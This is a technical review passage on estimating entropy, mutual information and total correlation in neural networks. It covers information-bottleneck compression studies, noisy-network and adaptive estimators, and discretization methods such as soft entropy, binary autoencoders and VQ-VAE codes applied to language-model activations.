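Even for tanh, the result depends on where the bin edges lie. Saxe and colleagues tried spacing the edges evenly over tanh's input rather than its output, which makes the output bins much narrower near −1 and 1. Most layers of the tanh network then showed no compression. With bins as fine as the computer's number format allows, most layers stayed at ln 4,096 ≈ 8.3 nats, and only the smallest layers compressed, near the very end of training.

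Saxe and colleagues also used a kernel estimate, which assumes that Gaussian noise of variance σ² blurs each activation vector hᵢ. For P inputs, it gives an upper bound on the information in the blurred layer:

I ≤ −(1/P) Σᵢ ln [ (1/P) Σⱼ exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ].

The bound is ln P when all the vectors are far apart compared with σ, and zero when they all coincide. With σ² = 0.1, tanh layers compressed and ReLU layers did not, and a nearest-neighbour estimate of the entropy gave the same pattern. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because all three methods depend on the absolute size of the activations, which can grow without limit in a ReLU network. The ReLU layers also did not compress in a larger network for classifying MNIST digits. Saxe and colleagues describe the tanh version inconsistently. They report compression in general in the main text, but only in the final layer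 in a figure caption.

Their other experiments challenged the claims that the randomness of batches causes compression and that compression helps networks generalize. Tanh networks compressed just as much when each update used the full training set. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data compressed while they overfitted. A linear network, whose information they could calculate exactly after adding Gaussian noise, generalized well without compressing.

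In another linear network, only 30 of the 100 inputs affected the label. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs first grew and then fell, while total information about the input kept rising. The network discarded the irrelevant information while learning the relevant part, not in a separate later phase. A network can therefore learn to ignore part of its input without I(X;T) falling.

Saxe and colleagues also pointed out that adding noise only for the analysis can make two networks that compute the same function appear to hold very different amounts of information. For example, in a linear network that multiplies X by w₁ and then by w₂, dividing w₁ by ten and multiplying w₂ by ten leaves the output unchanged. But if X has variance 1 and the analysis adds noise with standard deviation 0.1 to the hidden value, the mutual information between X and the noisy hidden value falls from 2.31 nats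 at w₁ = 1 to 0.35 nats at w₁ = 0.1.

### Building noise into the network

Because the binned training curves of the original tanh network changed with the bin size, Goldfeld and colleagues replaced the bins with noise that was part of the network itself. Each hidden layer became

T = f(previous layer) + Z,

where Z is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation β in every neuron. The noise was present during training and passed on to later layers, so information about the input could not rise with depth. Dividing w₁ by ten in such a network really does harm the signal, because the noise stays the same size.

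To check that noise did not change the network too much, Goldfeld and colleagues trained convolutional networks on MNIST with different noise levels. They switched off the noise for testing and counted errors on the validation images. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over eight random starts.

| Noise during training | Number of errors |
|---|---|
| None | 50 ± 4.6 |
| β = 0.05 | 50 ± 5.0 |
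| β = 0.1 | 51 ± 6.9 |
| β = 0.2 | 86 ± 9.8 |
| β = 0.5 | 2,200 ± 520 |
| Dropout instead of Gaussian noise | 39 ± 3.9 |

Noise up to β = 0.1 had almost no effect on accuracy, and with small β the internal activations also stayed similar to those in the noiseless network, so a network with this much noise is a reasonable substitute for the ordinary one. At β = 0.5, the network made 44 times as many errors, so measuring it would be a poor way to learn about the original.

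### The Gaussian-mixture estimator

The information in a noisy layer is the entropy of T minus its average entropy when the input is fixed:

I(X;T) = h(T) − average over x of h(T | X = x).

Goldfeld and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Run n inputs through the network and record the layer's values s₁, …, sₙ just before its own noise enters.
2. Centre a Gaussian with standard deviation β on each recorded value and average these n Gaussians. This gives a known density g, called a Gaussian mixture, which approximates the density of T.
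3. Calculate the entropy of g by Monte Carlo. There is no simple formula for it, but one can draw random points from g and average −ln g over them.
4. For each input x, run the network many times with fresh noise and repeat steps 1 to 3 to estimate h(T | X = x). In the first hidden layer this step is unnecessary, because the entropy is that of the noise, (d/2) ln(2πeβ²) for d neurons.
5. Subtract the average of these conditional entropies from the estimate of h(T).

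The researcher knows the noise distribution exactly, so only the distribution of the centres has to be estimated from samples. Step 3, the Monte Carlo step, adds little error. For a tanh layer, its mean squared error is at most 2d(2 + β²)/(β²M), where M is the total number of random points. With ten neurons (d = 10), β = 0.1 and a million points, the root-mean-square error is at most about 0.06 nats.

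The larger error comes from approximating T by g. For a layer whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, with n inputs and n noisy runs per input, Goldfeld and colleagues prove that the expected error of the whole estimate is at most

[8cᵈ + d ln(1 + 1/β²)] / (4√n),

where c is a constant. Halving this bound takes four times as many samples at any width, but the factor cᵈ grows exponentially with the width of the layer, so the method is practical only for narrow layers.

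Even for the small tanh network, the theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee an expected error of 0.8 nats, about a tenth of the height of the plotted curves. Goldfeld and colleagues didn't have the computing resources for that many, so they used 4 million, after checking that adding more did not change the results. They acknowledge that a stable estimate can still be biased.

The bias arises because a mixture of n Gaussians can have at most ln n nats more entropy than the noise alone. Suppose the noise is small and the values of d neurons before noise are equally likely to be at any of the 2ᵈ corners of a cube. The true entropy exceeds the noise entropy by d ln 2. This is 6.9 nats for ten neurons, well below the limit of 15.2 nats for 4 million samples. For 128 neurons it is 88.7 nats, so the estimate would be at least 73 nats too low. Goldfeld and colleagues calculate that, for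 β around 0.1, avoiding substantial bias in the worst case takes at least 2^(0.99d) samples, or about 10³⁸ for 128 neurons.

No other estimator can avoid this exponential growth. Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues prove this in *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019), using activations drawn from an error-correcting code, a set of exponentially many points that can usually still be told apart after the noise is added. Estimating the entropy of the noisy activations then amounts to estimating a discrete entropy over all those points. Assuming that the activations have a smooth density does not help. Splitting the Gaussian noise into two independent parts and counting one as part of the activations gives them a smooth density, but the entropy to be estimated stays the same and is just as hard to estimate.

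### Binned information as a measure of clustering

Goldfeld and colleagues used a single tanh neuron to show why information can fall in a noisy network. The neuron had four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, and had to separate the last from the other three. With a weight of zero, all four inputs gave the same output, so the information was zero. As the weight grew, the outputs moved apart. Four fully distinguishable outputs would carry ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. Later, tanh pushed the three outputs of the same class together near −1. Once the noise (β = 0.01) makes those three indistinguishable, only 0.56 nats remain, the entropy of a three-to-one split. With much larger noise, the three were never distinguishable, so the information only rose.

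The noisy version of the original tanh network behaved the same way. With β = 0.005, the information in its three-neuron layer rose until epoch 28 and began to fall around epoch 80, when the activations started to cluster. With β = 0.01, compression was very mild, although the activations still clustered.

Goldfeld and colleagues then added a penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal, which keeps the neurons from saturating. The tight clusters and the compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. The test loss began to rise at about epoch 3,200 in the network that compressed, but not in the penalized network. This is evidence against compression as the cause of good generalization, though it comes from one small task.

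Compression can also occur without tanh. A linear version of the network lost information when its activations formed clusters in the narrower layers. The linear networks of Saxe and colleagues did not compress, but their inputs were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction and so contained no clusters.

To connect these results with the earlier ones, Goldfeld and colleagues also calculated the binned entropy of the noisy networks, using bins ten times as wide as β. The binned values differed from the estimated information but rose and fell at similar times. Binned entropy falls as activations crowd into fewer cells, and the group concluded that the earlier studies had tracked this clustering rather than a loss of information. Binned entropy is therefore a valid measure of clustering at the scale of the chosen bins, and it takes little compute.

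Binning a whole layer stops working when the layer is wide. In the MNIST network, even two bins per neuron put almost every one of the 10,000 images in its own cell, so the binned entropy stayed near ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 nats throughout training. Goldfeld and colleagues instead binned neurons individually and found that the entropy of most neurons in the third layer fell during training. They also found that, after one epoch, activations in the last two layers were closer together for images of the same digit than for images of different digits. These measurements support clustering in a larger network, but they do not provide a value for I(X;T).

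### Bins and noise that adapt to each layer

Saxe and colleagues had used one set of bins for all ReLU layers and all epochs. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) objected that the largest activation can differ by a factor of 100 between layers and epochs. If one layer reaches very large values late in training, this widens the bins for every other layer, and most of their activations may fall in the lowest bin.

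Chelombiev and colleagues proposed two alternatives. One chooses new bin edges for each layer at each epoch, so that every bin contains the same number of distinct activation values. The other uses the kernel estimate but scales the noise variance with the layer's largest activation. They applied both to networks with hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 neurons, trained on the original 12-bit task.

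Some ReLU networks now compressed, but the outcome varied with the random starting weights. In one network, two hidden layers compressed first and gained information later. In another they only gained information, and in a third they stayed roughly constant. The average over 50 networks showed no strong trend. Networks with several other activation functions without upper limits, including ELU and Swish, did compress on average. L2 regularization, which penalizes large weights, also produced strong compression in ReLU networks while their test accuracy continued to improve.

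Accuracy had no significant correlation with compression in the hidden layers, but it did in the last layer, which used softmax to output class probabilities. That layer has to map many inputs to nearly the same output to classify them well, so this correlation is weak support for the original theory.

Adaptive bins remove the effect of a layer's overall scale, but they change what the entropy estimate measures. If activations form a tight cluster with many distinct values, the method places many narrow bins inside it. For a single neuron whose activations are all different, bins with equal counts always give the same entropy, whether the values are evenly spread or tightly clustered. The method can therefore miss clustering that fixed bins would detect. Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators "were not rigorously derived". Their results do not contradict those of Saxe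 and colleagues, since the two studies measured the same kind of network at different resolutions.

### Reducing the dimension first

Two papers from 2023 tried to extend the noisy-network approach to wider layers by reducing the activations to a few dimensions before estimating anything.

Greenewald, Kingsbury and Yu (2023), in *High-Dimensional Smoothed Entropy Estimation via Dimensionality Reduction*, use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions with the most variance. They keep the top d of D directions, apply the Gaussian-mixture estimator to those, and treat the remaining directions as if they contained only noise:

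ĥ = (estimated entropy of the d kept directions) + ((D − d)/2) ln(2πeσ²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In their error bound, the exponential factor depends on d instead of D. But the bound also contains a term for the discarded variance, which does not shrink as the number of samples grows.

The added noise limits how much entropy the PCA step can miss. If λ is the largest variance among the discarded directions, the missing entropy is between zero and ½(D − d) ln(1 + λ/σ²), provided the PCA directions are accurate. If we reduce a 128-neuron layer to five dimensions and each discarded direction has the same variance as the noise, the limit is ½ × 123 × ln 2 ≈ 43 nats. The method is accurate only if the discarded variance is well below the noise or few directions are discarded.

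Greenewald and colleagues first tested the method on the small tanh network, where projections to three or five dimensions reproduced the trends of the full estimate. They then applied it to a noisy convolutional network trained on MNIST, with 10,000 samples. The estimates stayed clearly below the ceiling of 9.2 nats, especially in deeper layers, and varied little during training. This gap is partly a result of the projection, since images that differ in 128 dimensions can overlap in three or five, so it does not establish that the network itself discarded the information.

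Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, also compress the input. They train an autoencoder, a network that reduces an image to a few numbers and reconstructs it from them, and compress the layers with PCA. They then apply the weighted Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator, which performed best in their tests on synthetic images with known mutual information. Those images were generated from only two or four underlying variables, so they suited the method well.

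Butakov and colleagues prove that, for any amount of mutual information, there are variables X and Y for which the best linear compression of X retains none of it. For example, suppose X has one coordinate with variance 100 that is unrelated to Y, and another with variance 1 that nearly determines Y. Reducing X to one dimension with PCA keeps the first coordinate and discards all the information X contains about Y. The compression loses no mutual information if the discarded part is noise independent of both the retained part and Y.

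Their test network had three convolutional and two fully connected layers, with random noise after each layer. They reduced both the MNIST images and the layers' activations to four dimensions, although earlier work had put the intrinsic dimension of MNIST at about 12 or 13. I(X;T) rose and fell several times, in a different pattern in each layer, with no clear large-scale compression phase. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the training loss. Because these curves measure only the information shared by the two four-dimensional summaries, a rise could mean that the layer gained information about the image, or that information it already held moved into the four directions that PCA kept.

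## Measurements on language models after discretizing activations

The joint binning used on small networks fails for language models because almost every activation falls in its own bin. Researchers have instead replaced each activation with a simpler code whose entropy they can estimate by counting.

| Method | Code | Largest possible entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Bins per dimension | One bin label for each coordinate, counted separately | ln(number of bins) per coordinate |
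| Soft assignment | Weights on 100 random directions | ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats |
| Binary autoencoder | Thousands of bits from a trained network | One bit per code bit |
| VQ-VAE | One entry from a trained codebook of 64 to 1,024 | 4.2 to 6.9 nats |

The entropy measured after discretizing activations is the entropy of the code. The exact entropy at a given position is the same at every layer and every stage of training, so any difference in measured entropy between layers or training stages reflects how the activations are arranged at the code's resolution.

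### Separate bins for each dimension

Conklin and Smith (2024), in *Representations as Language*, count each coordinate on its own. They divide the range between a coordinate's smallest and largest observed values into N equal bins, compute the entropy of the bin labels, and average over all D dimensions:

H = −(1/D) Σ_d Σ_n p(d,n) ln p(d,n),

where p(d,n) is the share of activations whose coordinate d falls in bin n. They add the Miller–Madow correction, which raises each entropy slightly to offset the downward bias of counting, and rescale the result so that 1 means evenly filled bins and 0 means a single occupied bin.

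A histogram of a single coordinate needs little data, but its range depends on the smallest and largest samples. With 30 bins, a Gaussian coordinate has a normalized entropy (entropy divided by log 30) of about 0.87 when the range comes from 1,000 samples and 0.75 when it comes from a million. The larger sample includes more extreme values, which makes the bins wider and lowers the entropy.

Stretching or shifting a single coordinate doesn't change the measure, but rotation can, although Conklin and Smith describe it as invariant to linear transformations. For example, two independent coordinates that are each −1 or 1 with equal probability have an average entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. After a 45-degree rotation, each coordinate takes three values with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and the average rises to 1.04 nats. The joint entropy is still 1.39 nats, so the total correlation rises from zero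 to 0.69 nats. If the activations are jointly Gaussian, however, every coordinate's distribution has the same shape, so the score is about the same in any basis, whether or not the coordinates are correlated.

The experiments used small encoder–decoder transformers, with 64, 128 or 256 hidden dimensions, to translate sentences into formal queries. On the larger dataset, the 128-dimension model fitted its training data by step 1,000. Its dimension-wise entropy then fell slowly, and its accuracy on new combinations of familiar words began to rise only about 10,000 steps later. The final entropy was 0.953 out of a maximum of 1, so it fell by less than 0.05 in total.

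Larger models had lower entropy per dimension, but they didn't necessarily hold less information overall, since the 256-dimensional model has four times as many coordinates as the 64-dimensional one. Conklin and Smith compare this to Morse code, which uses fewer symbols than the alphabet but longer messages. They acknowledge that the measure tracks dependence between dimensions only to a limited extent. A fall in average entropy per dimension could come from lower joint entropy, lower total correlation or both.

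### Soft assignment to random directions

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, wanted one code for the whole activation, but they argue that joint binning needs too much memory. For a model with 64 layers of 5,120 dimensions, marking which of 50 bins each coordinate falls in takes 8.4 billion entries for a single text of 512 tokens. Storing bin numbers instead would take much less memory, but the joint cells would still be nearly empty. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) clustered the activations of a six-layer transformer. Doing the same for this model would require a separate clustering for each layer and checkpoint, or 9,600 for its 64 layers and 150 checkpoints.

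Their alternative, soft entropy, comes from Conklin's thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It works as follows:

1. Divide each activation z by its length, which gives a point z̄ on the unit sphere.
2. Draw m = 100 random directions w₁, …, w₁₀₀ on the same sphere.
3. Give each direction a weight that depends on its cosine with the activation:

   pᵢ(z) = exp(z̄·wᵢ/ε) / Σⱼ exp(z̄·wⱼ/ε).

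4. Average the weights over all activations in a layer to get p̄₁, …, p̄₁₀₀, and compute H = −Σ p̄ᵢ ln p̄ᵢ.
5. Divide by ln 100 and average over the layers.

Estimating soft entropy takes one pass through the model and doesn't require storing activations. The thesis describes soft entropy as the entropy of a "descriptor distribution" and distinguishes it from differential entropy.

### Calibrating the temperature

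The temperature ε controls how concentrated the weights are on the closest directions. In d dimensions, the cosine between an activation and a random direction has a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is 1/64 for d = 4,096. With ε = 1, all 100 weights would be within about 5% of their average, so every layer would look uniform.

Conklin and colleagues therefore calculate ε for each model width. They treat soft assignment as an approximation to blurring. The blur is a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a Gaussian on a sphere, with density proportional to exp(cosine/ε). The quantity they want is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the blurred activations and the uniform distribution U. This is largest when all activations point the same way, when it equals D(V‖U), the divergence of a single blur V. The estimate, ln m − H, is at most ln m. They choose ε so that the two limits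 match:

D(V‖U) = ln m, which gives ε ≈ 1/√(2d ln m).

To leading order, D(V‖U) is 1/(2dε²), and solving for ε gives the approximation. More exact bounds are used in practice. With 100 directions, ε is about 0.0073 for 2,048 dimensions and 0.0051 for 4,096. A cosine divided by ε has a standard deviation of √(2 ln 100) ≈ 3.0 at any width, so models of different widths get comparable weights.

The calibration doesn't make the code finer. In 4,096 dimensions, the closest of 100 random reference directions is typically about 88 degrees from the activation, so activations are almost perpendicular to every reference direction. A point drawn from the calibrated blur is typically about 87 degrees from the blur's centre.

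Normalization removes the length of the activation vector, so z and 10z receive the same code. Conklin and colleagues cite evidence that length mainly reflects how common a word is. The blur also removes small differences in direction. Activations with only 100 possible values, one along each reference direction, would have a soft entropy of ln 100. Activations spread evenly over the whole sphere would have almost the same soft entropy, although they could take far more distinct values.

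Adding the same large vector to every activation doesn't change their differential entropy, but it does lower their soft entropy, because the activations then all point in nearly the same direction. The soft entropy falls to about 2 nats, the typical entropy of one activation's weights.

### Mutual information from soft entropy

For a label X, such as the current token, Conklin and colleagues compute

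I(X;Z) = H(Z) − Σ P(x) H(Z | X = x).

H(Z | X = x) uses only the activations with label x. Within one layer, suppose we replace each activation z with the index i of one direction, drawn at random with probability pᵢ(z). Before the division by ln 100, the formula gives the mutual information between X and this index. Drawing the index cannot add information about X, so apart from sampling error, this value is a lower bound on the mutual information between X and the activation itself.

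The bound is loose. The random draw adds about 2 nats of entropy even when the activation is fixed, so the estimated information about any label can be at most about 2.6 nats. The highest value for the current token among the tested models was 0.15 after normalization, or about 0.7 nats.

Complexity here means the information that an activation Z carries about preceding tokens, and expressivity means the information it carries about following tokens. Most long contexts occur only once, so the measurements use contexts of one to four tokens. Z is the activation at a single position, even when the context has several tokens.

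### Training curves for OLMo2

Conklin and colleagues applied this method to saved checkpoints of OLMo2, a family of open language models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Each estimate used 10,000 samples of web text, with up to 512 tokens per sample.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, expressivity for single tokens rose at first, then held steady while complexity began to fall as the training loss levelled off. This resembles the two phases that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported for small networks. For sequences of three or four tokens, complexity and expressivity both fell in the second phase. The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The smallest model completed the first phase, but its curve then oscillated and slowly moved away from what the paper treats as optimal compression.

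The pattern was less consistent in other models. SmolLM2 1.7B behaved much like the smallest OLMo2 model. Pythia 1.4B showed both phases, but Pythia 6.9B was still expanding late in training, which Conklin and colleagues attribute to too little training data.

The OLMo2 7B pattern held with 50 directions instead of 100, and with instruction data or exam questions instead of web text, so it is unlikely to be an artifact of one set of directions or one corpus. The fall in complexity means that, at this very coarse angular resolution, activations for the same token became harder to tell apart from activations in general. It does not show that the model discarded information, because the exact activation still determines the current token.

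The claim of optimal compression is weaker. The paper compares each model with the line where expressivity equals complexity, and measures optimality by the ratio of expressivity to complexity. The data-processing inequality guarantees that expressivity cannot exceed complexity when X is the entire preceding text, but not when X is only the last token or the last few. For example, an activation that encoded only a prediction of the next token could carry more information about that token than about the current one.

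Rare sequences also push the ratio towards 1. If every sequence occurred only once, each conditional entropy would be estimated from a single activation, whether the label described the preceding or the following text. The two estimates of mutual information would then be equal, whatever the model had learned. Models move closer to the line as the sequences get longer, but sparse counts would produce the same trend. Conklin and colleagues report that estimates for up to three tokens start to settle by 5,000 samples, but that those for four tokens are noisy and some cross the line.

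### Predicting benchmark scores

In a separate test, Conklin and colleagues compared 47 open-weight models from six families. They correlated each information measure with the models' average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following:

| Measure | Spearman correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity, single tokens | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, single tokens | 0.08 |
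| Expressivity divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information is the mutual information between the activations and a label that records whether human raters preferred or rejected a response. Its correlation of 0.76 is the strongest result in the study. The estimate is better supported than those for token sequences, since each of the label's two values covers thousands of responses.

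The correlation doesn't establish that representing preferences improves performance. In the dataset, the preferred response is often the more correct one, so a model that can recognize correct answers should better separate preferred responses from the others. Conklin and colleagues give this as a likely reason the measure predicts scores in mathematics and factual knowledge. The 47 models also aren't independent, since those in the same family share data and training methods.

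### One-bit codes from a binary autoencoder

A code with only 100 categories cannot represent hundreds of nats. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use thousands of bits instead. Their network multiplies an activation h by a matrix, turns each result into 1 if it is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and reconstructs the activation linearly from the bits:

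b = step(h W_in)

ĥ = b W_out + c,

where c is a constant vector. By default there are four times as many bits as dimensions, or 8,192 for the 2,048 dimensions of Llama 3.2-1B. Training minimizes

average of ‖h − ĥ‖ + α_e · H + α_c · Σ_{i≠j} |cov(bᵢ, bⱼ)|.

The reconstruction error keeps the code informative, the entropy term H discourages unnecessary bits, and the covariance term discourages pairs of bits from varying together. The default weights α_e and α_c are both 10⁻⁷. A step function has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead.

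After training, Cho and colleagues estimate the entropy by adding up the entropies of the individual bits. If bit i equals 1 with frequency xᵢ, the standard formula is

H = −Σ [xᵢ log₂ xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) log₂(1 − xᵢ)].

The paper prints the entropy formula as −Σ xᵢ log₂ xᵢ, which omits the term −Σ (1 − xᵢ) log₂(1 − xᵢ). Its appendices refer back to the printed formula. A fair bit has an entropy of 1 bit, but the printed formula gives 0.5. The gap is smaller for a bit that equals 1 only 1% of the time, which has an entropy of 0.081 bits, while the formula gives 0.066.

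The paper's synthetic test suggests that the software used the full formula. Cho and colleagues chose r random perpendicular directions in 2,048 dimensions, flipped a fair coin for each, and added up the directions whose coins came up heads. The resulting vectors have exactly r bits of entropy. For r between 0 and 512, the estimates closely matched r, whereas the printed formula would have given r/2 if the network had learned one bit per coin. Without the entropy and covariance terms in training, the estimates were too high.

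The test suits the method unusually well because its underlying variables are binary, independent and linearly combined. It cannot show how well the method works when those variables depend on one another.

### Why adding up bit entropies is not enough

Bits can remain dependent after their covariance is removed. In the earlier example of two coin flips and a third bit that records whether they differ (their XOR), every pair of bits is independent, so the covariance penalty is zero. But the individual entropies add up to 3 bits and the joint entropy is only 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1 bit.

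Suppose a language model represents two yes-or-no properties along two directions and uses a third direction for whether they differ. A binary autoencoder could then learn three bits, where the third is the XOR of the first two. Its decoder is linear, and XOR is not a linear function of the first two bits, so an accurate reconstruction needs all three.

Adding up the entropies of individual bits can greatly overestimate their joint entropy, even when the covariance penalty is zero. From 13 independent coin flips, one can form 8,191 different bits by taking the XOR of every nonempty group of flips. Any two of these bits are independent, so a code for Llama 3.2-1B could contain all of them with no covariance penalty. Their entropies would add up to 8,191 bits, although their joint entropy is 13 bits. Training on the entropy term would discourage such a redundant code, but a zero penalty does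 not rule it out.

The sum is still an upper bound on the entropy of the code, apart from sampling error. It does not bound the entropy of the activation in either direction, because ignoring dependence between bits makes it too high, while the detail lost in binarization can make it too low.

That loss is substantial in practice. When Cho and colleagues reconstructed activations of Llama 3.2-1B from their bits, the average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.68 at layer 5 and 0.82 at layer 14, compared with 1 for a perfect reconstruction.

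### Entropy across the layers of Llama 3.2-1B

Cho and colleagues ran 262,144 texts through Llama 3.2-1B and recorded the activations at token positions 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024. They trained a separate autoencoder for each combination of layer and position. At every layer, the estimated entropy rose with position and then levelled off. Deeper layers reached higher values and levelled off later. The estimates for this model stayed below 700 bits.

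They interpret the plateau as a layer's bandwidth, a limit on how much information about the text the layer can carry. But the exact entropy keeps growing with the length of the text, so the plateau is better evidence of a limit on what this kind of code can reconstruct under this training penalty.

Part of the increase with depth may occur because activations are longer in deeper layers. If all activations double in length, the reconstruction error doubles but the penalty for using bits stays the same, so training favours a code with more bits. In another experiment on the same model, the autoencoder's reconstruction error was about ten times as large at layer 14 as at layer 5. To compare layers fairly, one would rescale their activations or require the same relative error at each layer.

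Cho and colleagues also gave the model sentiment-classification prompts with zero to eight solved examples and measured the activation just before the answer. More examples led to lower entropy, and they concluded that the model learns from examples by removing irrelevant information. But longer prompts contain more text, so the exact entropy should normally rise. A more cautious interpretation is that the activations cluster more tightly around a few possible answers.

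Cho and colleagues also tried to test the estimator on real activations by feeding the model random sequences of r tokens, each chosen from two options, so the input had r bits of entropy. The estimates at layer 12 were consistent with an upper limit of r. They caution that this is not a strong benchmark, because the activation might not retain the whole sequence, so the true value could be below r. The injectivity theorem largely removes this uncertainty for the final position. In exact arithmetic, the true entropy there is almost surely r bits, and any shortfall in the estimate comes from the autoencoder. But the theorem doesn't determine how much of that information a code of a given precision should recover.

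### Codebook entries from a VQ-VAE

To find out whether a model's computation on a prompt already contains information about tokens it will generate later, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, compress each group of activations into a single number. They use a vector-quantized variational autoencoder (VQ-VAE). An encoder turns the group of activations into a vector r, they replace r with the nearest of K learned codebook vectors, and a decoder reconstructs the activations from that codebook vector. The single number, called the code, is the index of the chosen codebook vector.

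The training loss is

L = L_rec + λ_q L_vq + λ_cos L_cos + λ_ent L_ent.

L_rec is the squared reconstruction error, and L_vq moves the encoder's outputs and the codebook vectors closer together. L_cos penalizes codebook vectors that point in similar directions, and L_ent adds a penalty when the encoder uses only a few codebook entries. Codebooks ranged from 64 entries for one final-layer activation to 1,024 for all the activations in a prompt.

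To compare two groups, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues count how often each pair of codes occurs together and apply the ordinary formula for discrete mutual information. Because each code is a function of its group, the true mutual information between the codes is a lower bound on the mutual information between the original activations. With a 64-entry codebook on one side, the mutual information between the codes cannot exceed 4.2 nats.

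Each result is divided by the largest one in the same experiment. Only the relative values are interpreted, because the absolute values depend on the number of codebook entries and the encoder discards an unknown amount of information.

With K₁ and K₂ possible codes and N samples, counting also introduces a bias of about

(K₁ − 1)(K₂ − 1)/(2N) nats.

For codebooks of 1,024 and 64 entries, the bias is 0.32 nats with 100,000 samples and 0.03 with a million. The bias is positive, because when two codes are independent the true value is zero and an estimate from counts can't be negative. The paper's appendix gives the bias a negative sign and adds a correction that should be subtracted. The mistake probably had little effect on the results, since Ustaomeroglu and colleagues had many samples and report that different estimators gave essentially identical values.

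They validated the method on pairs of labels with known mutual information. Label A had 1,024 equally likely values, and B equalled A with probability p and otherwise took one of the other values at random. At p = 0.5, the mutual information is 2.8 nats. They assigned a set of real activations to each label, trained VQ-VAEs without showing them the labels, and measured the mutual information between the codes. The normalized estimates rose and fell with the true value for every codebook size, and larger codebooks gave closer estimates. The estimates were still in the correct order when each label had 16 unrelated sets of activations. This supports comparisons in which only the strength of dependence changes, but gives weaker support for comparing different positions, because their codes may lose different amounts of information.

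### Evidence of planning

The planning experiments mostly used small GPT-style models trained on artificial tasks. When a model continued sentences from a formal grammar, the mutual information between the prompt's code and the generated token was highest for the first token and fell to about a fifth of that value ten tokens later. In a path-finding task, the prompt listed the connections in a graph and the model had to write a route between two nodes. Here the mutual information did not decline steadily, and on short routes it was higher for the second intermediate node than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal.

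They also designed graphs with two correct routes and one decoy, none of which shared intermediate nodes. For prompts that the model solved, they compared the information about the correct route it had not chosen with the information about the decoy:

| Training objective | Ratio, short routes | Accuracy, short routes | Ratio, long routes | Accuracy, long routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the next token | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
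| Predict several tokens | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

A ratio above 1 suggests that the prompt's activations distinguish the unused correct route from the decoy. This comparison is more convincing than the one between token positions because the unused route and the decoy use the same encoder and the same kind of code.

Even after normalization, a decline in estimated mutual information at later positions is hard to interpret. If a model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt determines every later activation, so the exact mutual information equals the entropy of the later activation, however far ahead it is. A decline in the estimate could mean that the prompt's code, which has at most 1,024 values, retains less of what determines the later tokens. It could also mean that the codes for later tokens have lower entropy, which limits the mutual information. Reporting the entropy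 of each code with the mutual information would help to separate these explanations.

### From codes to total correlation

Total correlation requires the entropies of the parts and of the whole at the same resolution, so one cannot combine results from different codes. For example, with 30 bins per coordinate and a range set by a million samples, the individual entropies of 2,048 independent Gaussian coordinates add up to about 5,200 nats. Soft entropy gives the whole vector at most 4.6 nats. Subtracting this from the sum would give a total correlation of more than 5,190 nats, although the true value is zero.

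Codebooks can give a lower bound on the total correlation between parts of an activation if each part has its own code. One could split an activation into two halves, train a separate VQ-VAE on each, and measure the mutual information between their codes. With 1,024 entries per codebook, the result could be at most 6.9 nats, and the counting bias would be about 0.5 nats with a million samples. With more parts, empty cells soon become a problem again. Ten parts with only 64 codes each have about 10¹⁸ possible combinations, so counting alone cannot estimate their joint entropy.

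## Measurements built on covariance and Gaussian assumptions

If activations were jointly Gaussian, their covariance matrix would determine every joint and marginal entropy, and therefore the total correlation. A 4,096-dimensional residual stream has about 8.4 million distinct variances and covariances, and a computer can estimate all of them in one pass through the data. Real activations are not Gaussian, so a researcher needs to know whether the resulting estimate is too high or too low.

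### Total correlation from a correlation matrix

Let d jointly Gaussian coordinates have variances σ₁², …, σ_d² and covariance matrix Σ. Their marginal entropies add up to ½ ln[(2πe)ᵈ σ₁² ⋯ σ_d²], and their joint entropy is ½ ln[(2πe)ᵈ det Σ]. Subtracting the second from the first gives

TC = −½ ln[det Σ / (σ₁² ⋯ σ_d²)] = −½ ln det R,

where R is the correlation matrix. The last step works because dividing each row and column of Σ by a standard deviation produces R and divides the determinant by the product of the variances. Kraskov and colleagues used this formula to calculate the true values in their tests.

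The total correlation is zero when every correlation is zero (det R = 1) and infinite when one coordinate is an exact linear combination of others (det R = 0). Weak correlations add up. If every pair among 4,096 coordinates has a correlation of 0.01, the mutual information between any two is only 0.00005 nats, but the total correlation is 18.7 nats.

For data that are not Gaussian, the formula can give a result that is too low or too high. The two Gaussians with correlation 0.8 share 0.51 nats. Replacing every value with its exponential leaves the mutual information unchanged but lowers the correlation to 0.71, so the formula returns 0.36 nats. According to *An information theoretic approach to statistical dependence* (2009), the result is generally too low when the dependence has a Gaussian form and the marginals do not.

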